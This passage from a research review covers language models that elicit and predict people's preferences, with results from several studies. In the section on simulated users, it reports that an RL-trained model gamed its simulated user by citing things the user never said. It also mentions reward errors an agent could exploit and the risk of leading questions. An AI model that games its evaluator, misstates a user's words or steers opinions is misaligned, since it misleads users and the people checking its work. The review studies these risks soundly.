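| Beer | 35% | 41% | 48% | 54% |
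| Credit cards | 51% | 66% | 63% | 75% |

Arcanjo and colleagues also calculated how many people a company would have to survey to match the language model. Measured by log-loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, the company would need between about 6 and 40 people. Measured by accuracy, it would need no more than about 6, except for beer, where it would need about 65. With at least 25 respondents, a survey estimated average preferences at least as well as the language model did on every dataset. A company that can survey even a few dozen customers should usually do so.

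A model that predicts preferences from someone's age and sex may also rely on stereotypes. The study didn't test for this directly, but adding personal details lowered accuracy on four of the seven datasets. For credit cards, the details covered only age, gender and income, and accuracy fell by 3 points. For journeys in London, they also included practical facts, such as whether the person had a driving licence, and accuracy rose by 15 points. The details about American car buyers included a practical fact too, access to charging at home, but they didn't improve accuracy.

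One safeguard is to leave such details out, which reduces performance only slightly on most of these datasets. Another is to keep the prior broad, so that a person's own choices can soon outweigh it. The language model's stated uncertainty ranges were too narrow for this, so the researchers had to widen them about 16-fold. As a further safeguard, GUIDE presents rules learned from survey data, such as "older investors have shorter time horizons", as English sentences that a developer can edit or delete before the system uses them.

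### Preferences that users can read and correct

In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) developed a way for people to read and correct what a preference model has inferred from their choices, as renters could with their profiles in Apt Decision. They had a language model give reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, then condense the reasons into 10 dimensions, such as emotional depth and suspense for films. They then located each dimension within the 4,096 numbers that another model used to represent an option.

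They tested the method in two preregistered experiments, with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films. Each person made 20 choices. Some also saw three inferences after each choice, for example that they love highly emotional films. One group could confirm or remove each inference, and another could change it on a five-level scale. The table shows the effect on the accuracy of predictions, in percentage points:

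| Change | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions instead of 10 random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Adding the option to confirm or remove inferences | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Adding the option to change their level | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The drop of 0.7 points could easily be chance. People's corrections helped most when the system had seen few choices.

People in all four groups that gave feedback preferred the summary of their tastes that used their feedback, even in the film group whose confirmations and removals had not improved the predictions. A user's approval of a written profile is therefore weak evidence that it predicts her choices.

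A system can instead check stated rules against choices. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) presents CLIPR, a system for assistants and household robots that turns a short conversation into rules such as "Always serve drinks cold". If its decisions get worse, CLIPR may ask for clarification and propose a revised rule. It adopts the revision only if it does at least as well with the new rules on the decisions it has already made. When a simulated user deliberately gave misleading answers, CLIPR accepted only 8 of 33 proposed changes.

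In a study with 30 people, CLIPR made the preferred choice in 84% of familiar kitchen situations, compared with 70% for GATE, which used the raw transcript. In unfamiliar situations the scores were 87% and 85%, a difference that could be due to chance. CLIPR could also ask for clarification after the first conversation, so its advantage may not come entirely from writing rules.

GUIDE asks investors about contradictions in their preferences. If it gives a high rank to a portfolio that breaks a rule the investor stated, it can ask whether the rule is absolute. It also downgrades a hard rule to a soft one if the investor's choices keep breaking it. A similar letting site could ask the tenant who insists on a walk of under 30 minutes whether they would consider an excellent flat 32 minutes away.

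### Personal reward models

The same approach can produce a reward model for one person. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024) asked 21 people what counts as respectful behaviour by a simulated apple picker that shares a grid of orchards with other agents. Each person watched a varied set of clips and said whether the picker had been respectful and why. GPT-4 Turbo then guessed which features mattered to them, such as staying in its own orchard, and suggested others they might consider, such as picking up rubbish. Finally, the system asked about a clip it could not classify with confidence. The language model used this conversation to give new clips a reward of 1 for respectful behaviour and 0 otherwise.

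The participants had quite different ideas of respect. They mentioned 12 features between them, and only one pair of people relied on the same set. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is 50% for guessing:

| Reward model | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Language model with the full conversation | 68% |
| Language model with only the first explanations | 59% |
| Neural network trained on 30 of the person's own labels | 59% |
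| Neural network trained on everyone's labels | 48% |

The pooled network did no better than guessing, which supports the case for personal models when people mean different things by the same word. Blair and colleagues conclude that reflection improved the language model's judgements. However, the full conversation also included an extra clip and explanation, so some of the improvement may have come from the added information. Even at 68%, the reward contains many errors that an agent trained on it could exploit.

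### When no question is needed

A system that can ask about anything also has to decide whether to ask. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests this decision on four kinds of problem, including a group choosing an apartment. The system should ask about a member's preferences only if the answer could change which apartment is best for the group. If no apartment meets the group's limits on rent and commuting, knowing more about preferences can't help, and the system should propose the smallest permitted change to the limits.

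The test had 4,320 problems in pairs. The same kind of information was in doubt in both problems of a pair, but only one required a question or a changed limit. GPT-6 Astra made the right decision on 93% of the problems and got both problems right in 86% of the pairs. Of its 321 errors, 303 came on problems where it could already have acted. Claude Sonnet 5 made 551 errors, 468 of them on such problems.

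On a subset of the problems, Claude's accuracy rose from 86% to 91% when the prompt specified what each kind of response must contain. Adding a request for evidence, such as the best action under each possible preference, raised it to 94%. Comparing those actions shows whether the missing answer matters.

These were logic problems with exact solutions. In ordinary use, an unnecessary question may take a few seconds, while a wrong purchase is much worse, so some extra caution is reasonable. But models don't always ask useful questions. Bose and colleagues cite an evaluation in which 29% of attempts to elicit preferences led to answers that suited the user less well than a generic answer.

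### Simulated users and leading questions

Much of the evidence for these systems comes from language models simulating users. Simulation lets researchers compare a recommendation with preferences they know exactly, which is impossible with real people. However, Li and colleagues found in the GATE study that GPT-4 imitated people well on the subjects of articles and email addresses, but not on the ethics of stealing bread.

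A model trained with a simulated user can also learn to exploit it. When Bose and colleagues used a simulated user that elaborated on every answer, the model trained by reinforcement learning began to refer to things the user had never said, and the simulated user accepted them. They therefore ran their main tests with simulated users that answered briefly and volunteered nothing. They report that human evaluations supported the realism of the benchmark's simulated users, but acknowledge that their tests didn't cover noisy, inconsistent or changing preferences.

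Most simulated users receive a complete set of preferences before the interview starts. Tests with them can show whether a system recovers existing preferences, but not whether its questions help people form new ones or push them towards an answer. The recorded choices in Arcanjo and colleagues' study came from real people, but those people never talked to the system.

Leading questions are a particular risk when a language model writes the questions, because each user may get a different one and nobody checks the wording beforehand. Li and colleagues compared the final judgements of people GPT-4 had interviewed with those of people who had only written a paragraph, and found no shift. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because with 20 to 30 people in each group, a change of 10 percentage points on a single question would be hard to distinguish from chance. The comparison would also miss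 changes that moved different people in opposite directions.

Some newer systems make suggestions on purpose. Blair and colleagues' system proposes features that the user hasn't mentioned, and Wojtowicz and colleagues' system displays its guess for her to correct. A suggestion may remind her of something she cares about, as the extra flats in FlatFinder were meant to do, or it may give her an opinion she didn't have. Researchers could distinguish these effects better by randomizing which features the system suggests to each person, then checking whether people's later choices follow the suggestions.
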